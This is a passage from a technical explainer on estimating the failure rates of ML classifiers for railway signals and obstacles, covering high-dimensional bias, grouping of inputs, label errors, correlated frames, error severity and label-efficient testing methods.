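|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
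| 200 | 14.1% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 2.2% | 15.7% |

With 1,000 dimensions, the classifier misses half of all dangerous inputs, although the two classes differ exactly as much as before. The last column shows the result if the engineers move the threshold by adding *d*/*n*₁ − *d*/*n*₂ to the difference for a dangerous input and subtracting it for a harmless one. This makes the two error rates equal but does not bring them back to 6.7%, because the line between the estimated means also points in a slightly wrong direction.

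In practice, engineers would also have to estimate how the measurements vary together. In the 200-dimension example, that would raise the miss rate to about 16.5% and the false alarm rate to about 7.2%. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) derives a threshold correction for this case and proves that it lowers the overall error rate. *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) does the same for a newer variant of the method.

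Both of these corrections count all errors equally. Amin Zollanvari and colleagues extended the idea to unequal costs in 2019, with a version of discriminant analysis that corrects the threshold so as to minimise the expected cost. In the example with 200 dimensions, suppose that 10% of inputs are dangerous and that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Expected cost |
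|---|---|---|---|
| True means known | 1.1% | 24% | 0.33 |
| Estimated means, usual cost formula | 3.6% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Estimated means, corrected | 1.3% | 33% | 0.42 |

The usual formula treats the estimated means as exact, so it lets through nearly three times as many dangerous inputs as the corrected version. Weighting misses correctly is not enough if the classifier's scores are biased against the rare class.

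The same bias can distort a calculated error probability. The two estimated means are about √11.2, or 3.35, apart because random errors push them apart. An engineer who took this for the true separation would calculate an error rate of Φ(−1.67), or 4.7%, for both classes, when the true miss rate is 14.1%. With 1,000 dimensions, the calculated rate would be 1.3% and the true miss rate would be 50%. Few real classifiers are this simple, and pixel values are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures do not carry over to a signal reader. But it is very common for a model fitted to a few examples in many dimensions to look more accurate than it is.

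A held-out test on 1,000 new dangerous inputs would reveal the miss rate, since the classifier would miss about 141 of them, but dangerous examples are scarce. If the engineers keep 50 of their 100 dangerous examples for testing, the estimated mean becomes less accurate and the uncorrected classifier's miss rate rises from 14% to 24%. Fifty test examples are also too few to establish that a miss rate is below about 6%, even if the classifier gets them all right.

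## Can inputs be sorted into groups whose errors can be counted?

Nobody can test every image, but an assessor may be able to sort images into groups of similar ones and deal with each group separately. For each group *i*, the assessor estimates its share of the inputs *fᵢ*, the classifier's failure rate in it *eᵢ*, and the cost of a failure *sᵢ*. Then

expected cost = Σ *fᵢ* × *eᵢ* × *sᵢ*

Suppose a signal reader has these results, counting only misses:

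| Group of stop signals | Share | Miss rate | Cost of a miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line, clear weather | 70% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Main line, fog or snow | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Sidings | 25% | 1% | 100 | 0.25 |

The expected cost is 1.95 per stop signal. Sidings produce 60% of the misses but only 13% of the cost, while the few main-line signals in fog or snow produce half of the cost. On a line where the three groups' shares are 55%, 20% and 25%, the expected cost would be 4.80 if the miss rate within each group stayed the same.

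Multiplying averages this way can give the wrong total. Suppose half of the main-line signals in fog protect junctions, where a miss costs 1,900, and the other half protect plain track, where it costs 100. The average is still 1,000. But if all the classifier's misses are junction signals, because many lights surround them, the group contributes 1.90 instead of 1.00. The sum is exact if cost and error are unrelated within each group, as when every failure in a group costs the same.

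Small groups make this condition easier to meet, but the engineers then have more groups to test.

### Why a fine grid fails

An obvious way to form small groups is to divide features such as distance, speed, brightness and rainfall into intervals. With 20 features and ten intervals each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, or cells. A camera taking 30 images a second would need about 100 billion years to record one image for each cell.

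Many of these cells hardly ever occur, so counting them exaggerates the problem. A more useful measure is how often a new image will fall into a cell that the test has not covered. Suppose the railway scenes vary very little, so that each feature is in its most common interval 90% of the time and otherwise spread evenly over the other nine, independently of the other features. Even then, 28% of new images would fall into untested cells after a million test images, and 11% after 100 million.

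Engineers can estimate this share from real data with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They divide the number of test images that are alone in their cell by the total number of test images. If 40,000 of a million test images are alone, about 4% of new images will fall into untested cells. An assessor who treats every untested cell as a possible miss therefore cannot claim an error probability below about 4%.

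Engineers sometimes settle for testing every pair of intervals from different features, such as heavy rain with low sun. Twenty features with ten intervals each have 19,000 such pairs, and each image covers 190 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen images can cover them all. But this method doesn't give an error probability, and it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

Another option is to group inputs by only the few features that determine how bad a miss is. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues suggest scoring pedestrian detectors in cars separately by distance. A car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h, so they propose one score for pedestrians 10 to 20 metres away and another for those 30 to 50 metres away. Each score combines precision, recall and bounding-box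 accuracy, with recall weighted most.

They have not tried this out, and a combined score lets fewer false alarms make up for more missed pedestrians. But distance is a sensible basis for groups because it has a large effect on the harm, and an assessor can check it with a laser scanner without relying on the developers or the network. The detector may still fail more often on children at dusk than on adults at noon, but this does not distort the sum if misses in the group are about equally harmful and the test images show children and dusk as often as they occur in operation.

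### Small cells around known images

Software engineers have long tested conventional systems on inputs that occur with the same frequencies as in use, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The paper distinguishes such tests from newer methods that look for as many adversarial examples as possible. Those methods help developers find weaknesses, but the number of errors they find cannot be used to estimate how often a network will fail in service.

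The method that Zhao and colleagues tried on the Siemens data combines operational frequencies with checks of small regions, or cells. Each cell should be small enough that all its inputs have the same true class. A program can then create random inputs in the cell, label them automatically and measure the failure rate. As Zhao and colleagues remark, a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly consistent, so the program has to compare the classifier's answers with the true class.

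They base the size of the cells on an observation that other researchers made in 2020. In several collections of real images, any two images from different classes were at least 2*r* apart, where *r* was three to seven times the size of the changes researchers usually make when they test robustness. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

The smallest distance between differently coloured Siemens points gave an estimated safe cell width of 0.004013, and the cells were 0.004 wide. If a cell still contained both colours, the method would count the classifier as always wrong there. This could never happen with the data used to choose the width, because no two points of different colours were close enough to share a cell.

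The estimate also depends on the sample, and a larger sample would probably contain a closer pair. If points can fall right up to the border between red and green, no width is small enough to keep every cell a single colour. A border with a length of 2, for example, would run through about 640 of the 62,500 cells, or 1% of them. The method would treat each of these cells as a single colour, which matters when it is used to establish an error rate of half a percent.

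The cell frequencies are uncertain too. Zhao and colleagues estimated them with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped hill over each data point and adds up the hills. Their hills had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so the estimate smoothed out sharp changes in the density. Hills near the edge also extend beyond the square, and the part outside is not counted in any cell. If the points were spread evenly, the cell frequencies would add up to about 0.71 instead of 1 unless the program rescaled them. The published formula includes no rescaling. Without it, the estimated error rate would be too low, though not by enough to explain why the bound was less than a third of the observed error rate.

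The method also treats the estimates for different cells as independent. With hills this wide, estimates for neighbouring cells rise and fall together, so the uncertainty of the total is larger than the formula gives.

Images have far too many cells to list, so the method keeps only the cells around existing images and estimates how common these are after compressing each image to a shorter list of numbers. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out most of what a train's camera will record. When the train moves forward a metre, the edge of a bright lamp moves to pixels that were dark, and their values change so much that even the next frame can lie outside the cell. Each cell contains slightly noisy copies of one picture, so testing the classifier there a thousand times shows how it handles noise but doesn't show how it handles new scenes.

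Compression may also hide how rare an image is. A person 300 metres away covers only a few pixels, and a program that compresses images can remove the person with little loss in average quality. Images with and without the person would then look equally common, although those with the person are far rarer and far more dangerous to get wrong.

Anyone can see that slight noise does not turn a clear picture of a red lamp into one of a green lamp. This is harder to confirm for a distant signal in fog, where the red and green images may differ by a faint tint in a few pixels. The severity of an error can also vary within a cell, since two almost identical night images of a red lamp may come from a siding and from a junction on the main line. Zhao and colleagues say their model can treat dangerous and harmless errors separately, but an assessor would need information that isn't in the image to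 judge how severe a miss is.

### Groups based on the network's answers

Human categories such as "person" and "tree" may not match the way a network processes images. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, see this as the main weakness of an ordinary test of an obstacle detector. Images that look like independent examples to a person may all exercise the same part of the network, while other parts remain untested. They therefore divide the images according to the network's own calculations:

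1. For each possible answer *j*, they add up the amounts by which other answers have a higher probability than *j*. The sum is zero exactly when *j* is the most probable answer.
2. They put two images in the same group if a chain of straight lines connects them through the space of all images and the sum for their common answer stays zero along the way. The network's answer must also stay correct throughout, or wrong throughout.
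3. A program goes through the training and validation images and tries to connect each one to a group it already has. If it cannot, it starts a new group.
4. During the final test, the program does the same with new images. A new group means that the earlier images had not shown everything the network does.

Each image on the straight line between two photographs is a mixture of the two. If both photographs show a person on the track, the image halfway between them shows two half-transparent people. A computer can check whether the network still answers "no obstacle" there, but no human has labelled the image, and it is unclear what the right answer would be. The assessor therefore has no good way to verify that the answer stays wrong along the whole line.

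Peleska and colleagues tested the grouping on handwritten digits. They treated 0, 1 and 2 as three types of obstacle and the other digits as an empty track. Apart from a few misclassified images, the program put the 60,000 training images into only five groups. Three of the four classes had one group each and the fourth had two. The calculation took about 3.4 hours for the "empty track" digits, the largest class.

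They conclude that the method finds groups effectively, but that five groups are too few to separate easy images from hard ones or minor errors from serious ones. Having so few groups may be typical of neural networks. In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues found that the inputs an image network assigns to the same class tend to form a connected region. On a railway, the images correctly classified as "person" might then form one huge group that includes both people in the train's path and people far from it.

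The trial also shows why the training images are a poor guide to how often each group occurs. The network mistook an "obstacle" for an empty track in six of the 60,000 training images, or 0.01% (the paper prints 0.1%). It made the same mistake in 52 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.52%. Only about 3,100 of the test images showed an "obstacle", so the network missed about 1.7% of them.

### An example with 330 kinds of error

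Peleska and colleagues use invented numbers to calculate how large a test would have to be, because no suitable set of real railway obstacles was publicly available. They assume ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together, which gives ten single types and 45 pairs, or 55 combinations. For each combination, they assume three groups of images in which the detector misses the obstacles, and three in which it reports them on an empty track. That makes 165 groups of misses and 165 groups of false alarms. Misses and false alarms each make up 2% of all images, so each group has a probability of 0.02/165, or about 0.00012.

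They want every batch of test images to contain at least one image from each group. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who gets a random coupon with each purchase and wants a full set. If *k* of the groups are still missing and each has probability *p*, the next new one takes 1/(*kp*) images on average. The first of the 330 groups takes about 25 images, and the last takes 8,250. The total is

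8,250 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/330) = 52,617

This is only an average, and about 43% of batches of this size would lack at least one group. Peleska and colleagues therefore use batches of 90,000, which contained every group in their simulations. The calculated probability that such a batch lacks a group is 0.6%. Some real groups would be rarer than others, and the rarest largely determines the batch size. A single group with a probability of one in a million would require well over a million images per batch.

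The test consists of five batches, or 450,000 images. The upper bound is the average share of misses in the batches plus a margin based on how much the batches differ:

bound = 0.020 + 7.173 × 0.00025 / √5

Here 0.00025 is the standard deviation of the share of misses across the five batches, and 7.173 is the factor from Student's *t* distribution for 99.9% confidence. Peleska and colleagues give the result as 0.0209.

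An ordinary count of misses in the same 450,000 images gives a bound of about 0.0206 at the same confidence, so grouping the images has not tightened the bound. The batch method's bound is slightly looser because it estimates the variation from only five numbers, which requires a factor of 7.173. An ordinary count calculates the variation from the error rate and the number of images, so its factor is 3.09. The shares of misses in the invented batches also vary unusually little. With 90,000 independent images per batch and a 2% share of misses, the standard deviation should be about 0.00047, which would raise the batch method's bound to 0.0215.

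Batches could be worth the extra margin if each came from a different line or season, because the differences between batches would then reflect how much the error rate varies by place and time. Randomly mixed batches cannot show this variation.

The groups do not reduce the number of images needed. By definition, the network is either right on every image in a group or wrong on every image in it, so each group's failure rate is 0% or 100%, and only the groups' frequencies are unknown. The frequencies of the groups it gets wrong add up to the overall frequency of misses, which an ordinary test measures directly.

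If every batch contains images from every known group, the assessor still has evidence, which a count would not provide, that the test exercised all the kinds of behaviour seen so far. Peleska and colleagues value the method mainly for this reason. The value of the evidence depends on whether the groups capture differences that matter, and the five groups in the digit trial give little reason to think they do.

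An assessor would also have to check whether an error rate refers to all images or only to those with obstacles. In the invented data, half of the images contain an obstacle, so a detector that misses an obstacle in 2% of all images does so in 4% of the images that contain one. Peleska and colleagues consider an error probability of up to 0.04 acceptable because they combine several detectors. For comparison, they describe an ordinary test whose 367,702 images all contain obstacles. If the limit of 0.04 also applies to images with obstacles, the bound of 0.0209 has to be doubled to about 0.042, and the invented detector narrowly fails.

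This total counts all misses equally. The groups distinguish types of obstacle, so an assessor could give a missed person a higher weight than a missed branch, but people close to the train and people far away could still share a group. Following a safety standard for autonomous products, Peleska and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. A network that recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath may overlook a hat on a table. To count such errors, somebody has to establish why the network gave each answer, which is much harder than checking the answer.

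### A group that nobody has seen

The final test might still contain no examples of some groups. To be safe, Peleska and colleagues assume that the network misses every obstacle in an unknown group, and they simulate how common such a group could be without appearing in the test. Every simulated batch contained the group when its probability was 0.0001, but one of the five batches did not when it was 0.00001. They conclude that an unknown group can have a probability of at most 0.00001.

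This is close to the rule of three, which gives 0.0000067 for 450,000 images at 95% confidence. At the 99.9% confidence used for the rest of the test, the bound would be 0.000015. A group with a probability of 0.00001 would be absent from all five batches about 1.1% of the time. The simulation's figure is therefore reasonable, although the simulation stops when one batch lacks the group, whereas the assessor cares about whether all five lack it.

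The rule of three also applies to all unknown groups combined. If images from groups not found in training made up more than 0.0000067 of the inputs, at least one would probably have turned up among the 450,000. If the final test does find new groups, Good's estimate gives the share of inputs that belong to groups still unseen. For example, if ten new groups appear once each in 450,000 images, the estimate is 10/450,000, or about 0.00002 of the inputs.

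Adding this figure to the estimated miss rate is cautious but unnecessary, because a bound from random images already covers every kind of input, including kinds absent from the test. The figure is useful in a weighted sum, where a rare group can add substantially to the expected cost. Peleska and colleagues regard an unknown group with a probability of 0.00001 as negligible, which is true of its share of errors when 2% of all images are misses. If the known misses are mostly branches with a cost of 1 and the unknown group consists of derailed coaches with a cost of 1,000, however, the unknown group adds 0.01 to the expected cost, half as much as all the known misses together.

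The calculation also requires images sampled at random from the railway. Peleska and colleagues expect that engineers will have to alter existing images extensively to get enough training and test data. In that case, the group frequencies would be those of the altered images, and finding no new groups would be weak evidence that none remain. A program that pastes known obstacles onto pictures of tracks will never produce an obstacle that nobody thought of.

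### Nested groups for very rare errors

Nested groups can greatly reduce the number of images needed. Peleska and colleagues discuss a method of this kind that Weijing Shi and colleagues published in 2016. It estimates a tiny error probability in steps, starting with a loose definition of an error and then tightening it.

Suppose a signal reader misses a "stop" when the signal's score falls below a threshold. Engineers first estimate the share of stop-signal images that score below a much higher threshold, then the share of those that score below the next threshold, and so on down to the real one. The product of these shares is the probability of a miss. With six steps and a share of 1% in each, it is 10⁻¹². If the engineers can draw 10,000 independent images for each step, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 25%. That takes 60,000 images, while an ordinary count would take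 about 10¹³ for the same precision.

But the engineers need new images from inside each group, and a train camera cannot supply them on demand. In the last step, only one image in ten billion would be difficult enough to qualify. The method suits simulators and artificial noise, where a program can start from a difficult example and vary it. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar technique for the random checks inside their cells. With a simulator, the result depends on whether difficult images appear with the right frequencies, and there are no real images that difficult to compare them with.

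Peleska and colleagues object that the method ignores the network's internal structure. They also argue that nobody needs to show such small error probabilities for a single network, since in 2023 training could not guarantee error rates below 1%.

### A region where the classifier may answer "go"

Carlevaro and colleagues use only two groups. One is a "probabilistic safety region", in which the classifier answers that the input is safe, and the other is everything else. For a signal reader, the region contains the images that it classifies as "go". They require that

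P(the signal shows "stop" and its image is in the region) ≤ ε

The engineers start with a classifier that gives each image a score and answers "go" if the score is negative. Adding a number ρ to every score makes the classifier more cautious, as lowering its threshold would. They choose the smallest ρ that leaves at most *r* − 1 stop signals from a calibration set in the region where the classifier answers "go". The binomial formula gives the number of calibration images needed for the requirement to hold with the chosen confidence.

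Like other bounds from random samples, this one does not depend on the dimension of the images. The engineers don't need to assume that nearby images belong to the same class or fill in empty cells. An assessor can verify the result with a correctly labeled random sample from the operational distribution. Carlevaro and colleagues describe the method as suitable when the distribution of the data may vary, but their guarantee assumes that it stays fixed.

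They also describe the requirement as a limit on the probability of "stop" among images in the region, but the formula limits the share of all images that both lie in the region and show "stop". The difference is small for a signal reader that answers "go" to 90% of images. But if the region contains only 0.002% of all images and ε is 0.002%, every image in it could show "stop" without violating the formula. An assessor who wants to know how far to trust the answer "go" has to divide ε by the region's share of all images.

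The engineers can calculate a region for several versions of the classifier and use the version with the fewest false alarms, if they correct the confidence level for the number of versions. A poor classifier also gets a valid region, but the region will be small, so the train will often stop for no reason.

Missing a stop signal at a busy junction can be more serious than missing one on a siding, but both count the same within the region. The engineers could instead sort the misses into a few bands by severity, give each band its own ε, and use the most cautious of the resulting values of ρ. Splitting the 5% chance of failure equally among three bands would require 37% more images for the same ε. Stricter limits would require many more. By the sample-size formula of Carlevaro and colleagues, an ε of 0.00002 for all misses requires 1.1 million images, but 0.000002 for the most serious of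 three bands requires about 15 million.

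## What goes wrong when errors are counted on large datasets?

A camera that takes 30 images a second records a million in about nine hours. If a classifier read a million stop-signal images without a miss, the rule of three would put its miss rate below three in a million. But the rule assumes that the labels are right and that the images are independent and come from the operational distribution. These assumptions are hard to check for a million images, and a weighted count also requires someone to judge how serious each error was.

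### Wrong labels

Suppose that 100,000 test images are labelled "stop", but 1,000 of them really show "go". A classifier that misses 0.1% of real stop signals makes 99 misses on the other 99,000. It also correctly classifies nearly all of the 1,000 mislabelled images, and each of those correct answers counts as a miss. About 91% of the roughly 1,100 apparent misses come from wrong labels. Even a flawless classifier would appear to miss 1% of stop signals and would fail a limit of 0.1%. A larger test with the same rate of label errors would make that failure more certain.

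Rechecking the 1,100 apparent misses one by one is better than subtracting the labels' error rate. An assessor who rechecks 10,000 labels and finds 1% of them wrong knows that rate only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the limit, so subtracting it doesn't solve the problem.

Wrong labels can also hide misses. In thick fog, an annotator and the classifier may both mistake a stop signal for "go". The test then records a correct answer, and nobody has a reason to look at the image again.

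Many of a classifier's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to find reports of cancers that Kentucky's registry must record. It appeared to miss 478 of 154,580 reportable cases, or 0.3%. The researchers read 30 of these and found nothing reportable in 26, so perhaps only 64 of the 478 were real misses. Independent reviewers also checked 300 reports labeled reportable and overturned 62 of the labels. With both corrections, the miss rate would be about 0.05%.

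This calculation leaves out 263,586 reports labeled "non-reportable". The reviewers also checked 300 of those and found one reportable cancer, which the classifier had caught. So the sample contained no cancers missed by both the label and the classifier, but by the rule of three, up to 1% of these reports could contain one. That would add about 2,600 misses and raise the miss rate to about 2%. To rule this out, reviewers would have to read thousands of reports on which the classifier and the label agree.

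Wrong labels are common even in the best-known test sets. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten of these sets and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of a set's labels were wrong. Later audits that reviewed whole datasets have found higher rates. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They argue that one pass is never enough at this scale, because annotators keep meeting questions that the guidelines don't answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. Railway annotators would have to decide, for example, whether a signal for the neighbouring track counts.

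*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. With this much disagreement, an error rate of 0.1% is meaningless. Guo also ran 66 classifiers on the photographs. All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong, and of those that the annotators could decide, 61% were mislabelled. In general, the fewer images the classifiers got wrong, the larger the share of those images that were mislabelled, so this problem gets worse as classifiers improve.

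A classifier can also learn the labels' mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. About 10.5% had wrong labels, yet the best published model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of the test set. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, the model must agree with most of them, and its true error rate is at least 9.3%, not the 1.2% calculated from the labels. One likely reason for this agreement is that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

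For obstacle detectors, the usual mistake is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street images for testing self-driving cars, and found at least 18% of the labels missing or inaccurate. If a person has no label, a detector that overlooks them has no error counted against it, while one that finds them is marked as giving a false alarm, so the count favours the more dangerous detector. Programs that search for label errors don't solve this, since even the best overlooked up to 66% of the errors.

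The number of missing labels in a dataset depends on which objects should count. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI they found 22,710 missing objects, equal to 57% of the original number, but many were tiny or in areas that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. Only 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and clear to at least 80% of the judges. That stricter count may be fair for a car in a town, but on a fast railway line it would leave out small, distant people, who are the ones the train could still brake for.

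Careful labelling is slow. In the pedestrian study, confirming the contents of one box took about two minutes of annotators' time. At that rate, rechecking the 1,100 apparent misses in the example would take 38 hours, and rechecking all 100,000 images would take about 3,500. A sensible compromise is to recheck every apparent miss, plus a random sample of the apparently correct answers large enough to bound the number of hidden misses.

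### A million frames can be worth two thousand images

If a raindrop on the lens makes the classifier miss a signal in one frame, the classifier will probably miss it in the next frame too. In the earlier example of near-identical frames, the classifier got either all images of a signal right or all of them wrong. Usually the dependence between errors is weaker, and we can measure it with a correlation.

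Let *p* be the miss rate, and count each image as 1 if the classifier misses the signal and 0 otherwise. This number has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the images come in clips of *m* frames, and the numbers for any two frames in a clip have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of misses in a clip is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ*p*(1 − *p*):

variance per clip = *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

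If different clips are independent, the observed miss rate over *n* images has variance

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With independent images, it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The dependent images are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same derivation for repeated answers from a language model. For a million frames in clips of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1,000,000/500.5, or about 2,000. Doubling the frame rate would give two million frames, but the effective size would still be about 2,000 if the correlation stayed the same. Doubling the number of clips would raise it to about 4,000, so more data helps here only if it comes from new encounters with signals.

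When clips differ in length, *m* has to be an average that gives long clips more weight. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) uses the sum of squared lengths divided by the sum of lengths. Suppose ten of the 1,000 clips come from trains that waited at a red signal for 50 minutes, and that these contain 90% of the million frames. The ordinary average length is still 1,000, but the weighted average is about 81,000, and the effective size falls to 25. Engineers can avoid this drop by testing a few frames from each encounter.

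The effective size also depends on what the engineers want to estimate. In one of Noonan's examples, 1,000 rows from a set of documents gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score, but as much as 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The relevant correlation is the one between errors, which can differ for misses and false alarms.

If the test finds no misses, the engineers can't estimate the correlation between misses, so the safe choice is to count each clip once. If it finds some errors, they can adjust an ordinary confidence interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier tested on 20 people with about 30 texts each. Intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time instead of the intended 95%. A further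 correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

Artificial variations of existing images add less evidence than the same number of new images would. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) turned 10,000 handwritten digits into 1,210,000 images by adding effects such as fog, snow and blur. This is a good way to study which distortions cause errors. But if the correlation between versions of the same digit were 0.5, the collection would provide only as much evidence about new handwriting as about 20,000 separate digits.

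### How bad was each error?

A typical dataset records what is in each image but not how fast the train was moving, which track the signal belonged to or whether another train was nearby. Without these facts, people have to guess how serious an error would be, and their guesses may differ widely.

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists grade the likely consequences of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Of 572 errors by language models, 72% were graded as moderate or high severity. But the radiologists' grades matched only 35% of the time, when 34% would be expected by chance. The 72% may therefore reflect how the radiologists used the scale more than how severe the errors were.

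Asking reviewers a simpler question may not help much. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that 12 clinicians judged whether errors in medical answers would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, rather than whether they would cause harm, because harm is hard to assess without the full history. Two reviewers agreed in 69% of cases, but they answered "yes" 80% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree in 68% of cases.

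Discussion can produce more consistent grades. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five experts examined all 676 apparent mistakes of a leading image classifier on part of ImageNet and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They found that only 378 were clearly mistakes, and graded 41% of those as major. But they counted a mistake as major if it was obviously wrong to a person, whether or not it was harmful. Missing a barely visible person in fog would be minor on this scale.

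The severity of an error often can't be judged from a single image. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking program drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose two detectors each miss the vehicle in 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing all of a given 14 frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If each of the second detector's misses has a 95% chance of being followed by another, its chance is about 5%. Counting errors in individual frames would give both detectors the same score.

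In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the car ahead prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) therefore defines hazards as sequences of errors and requires a separate argument to connect the probability of these sequences with the error rate per frame.

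Engineers should record speed, position, route and braking distance with the images, and keep the frames in order, because more images of the same kind won't supply the missing context. They can then calculate severity by a fixed rule, such as whether the train could still have stopped. People may still disagree about the rule, as Müller's raters might, but they can change it without regrading every error.

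### Machine labels with human checks

A language or vision model can label a million images for a fraction of what people would cost, but its mistakes may all skew the count in the same direction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model flagged 51 diagnoses in 300 generated texts. A human reviewer rejected 19 of them and found none that the model had missed. The model therefore put the rate at 17% instead of 11%, and the overestimate would probably be about as large with a million texts.

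Asking the same model several times helps little, because its verdicts are correlated, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out. By the formula for clips, 11 verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 give less information than two independent ones. Having people approve a model's suggested labels introduces another bias, because annotators tend to accept a proposed label when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues found this bias in some of their datasets but almost none in KITTI.

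Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. People check a random sample of the images, and the estimate is

λ × (machine's error rate on the unchecked images) + average of (human verdict − λ × machine verdict) on the checked images

A verdict is 1 if the classifier made an error and 0 if it did not. λ determines how much the estimate relies on the machine. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, because the second part of the estimate removes the bias.

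Suppose people check 10,000 images of stop signals and find 100 misses. On the same images, the machine reports 150 misses, of which 95 are real, so it overlooks five and wrongly reports 55 others. On another million images, it reports a miss rate of 1.48%.

| Method | Estimated miss rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.00% | 0.10 points |
| Machine labels only | 1.48% | 0.01 points |
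| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.98% | 0.08 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.63 | 0.99% | 0.06 points |

The estimate from machine labels alone looks the most precise but is off by about half a percentage point. This is why *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against treating such labels as real observations. With the best λ, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 24,500 human labels. Machine labels for a billion images would raise that number only to about 24,900, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

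This saving is useful for common errors, but the rule of three still applies to rare ones. If the machine fails to detect a kind of miss that occurs once in 100,000 images, 10,000 human labels have a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The correction would then be zero, and nothing would show that the combined estimate was wrong. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the estimate.

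### Choosing which images to label

Active testing reduces the number of images people need to label by choosing those likely to be most informative. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a second model, called a surrogate, estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each unlabelled image. A program then draws images at random, with a higher chance of drawing those with a higher expected error, and people label them. The engineers can retrain the surrogate on the new labels before drawing the next image.

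Such a sample overrepresents difficult images, so the engineers reweight the errors as in importance sampling. The standard formula also accounts for how the pool shrinks and the images' chances of being selected change as people label them.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead divides the pool into groups and decides how many images to label in each. Neyman's rule from survey statistics makes this number proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose a million stop-signal images include 10,000 difficult ones, and the classifier misses 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest. With 10,000 labels, the rule assigns about 2,300 to the difficult images, which are 1% of the pool. The estimate is then as precise as one from labeling about 66,000 images chosen at random. If errors are weighted by consequence,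 the rule uses the standard deviation of the weighted errors.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with machine labels. The method uses the human labels to correct the machine's predictions, as above, so different images are worth labelling by hand. The engineers learn little from labelling an image that the classifier surely gets wrong if the machine already predicts the error. They learn more from images the machine may have mislabelled.

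The confidence intervals for this combined method are valid only for large samples, and earlier examples showed that such approximations can fail badly when errors are rare. Active testing also estimates the error rate only for images in the pool, so if the pool contains no derailed coaches, no method of choosing images will show how the classifier handles them.

### Rare cases and new places

A large dataset can contain very few of the cases that matter most. In the Kentucky registry, the classifier appeared to miss only 0.01% of breast cancers and 0.05% of lung cancers, the two most common kinds. Its highest miss rates were for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue and gum, and all four real misses the researchers found were rare conditions.

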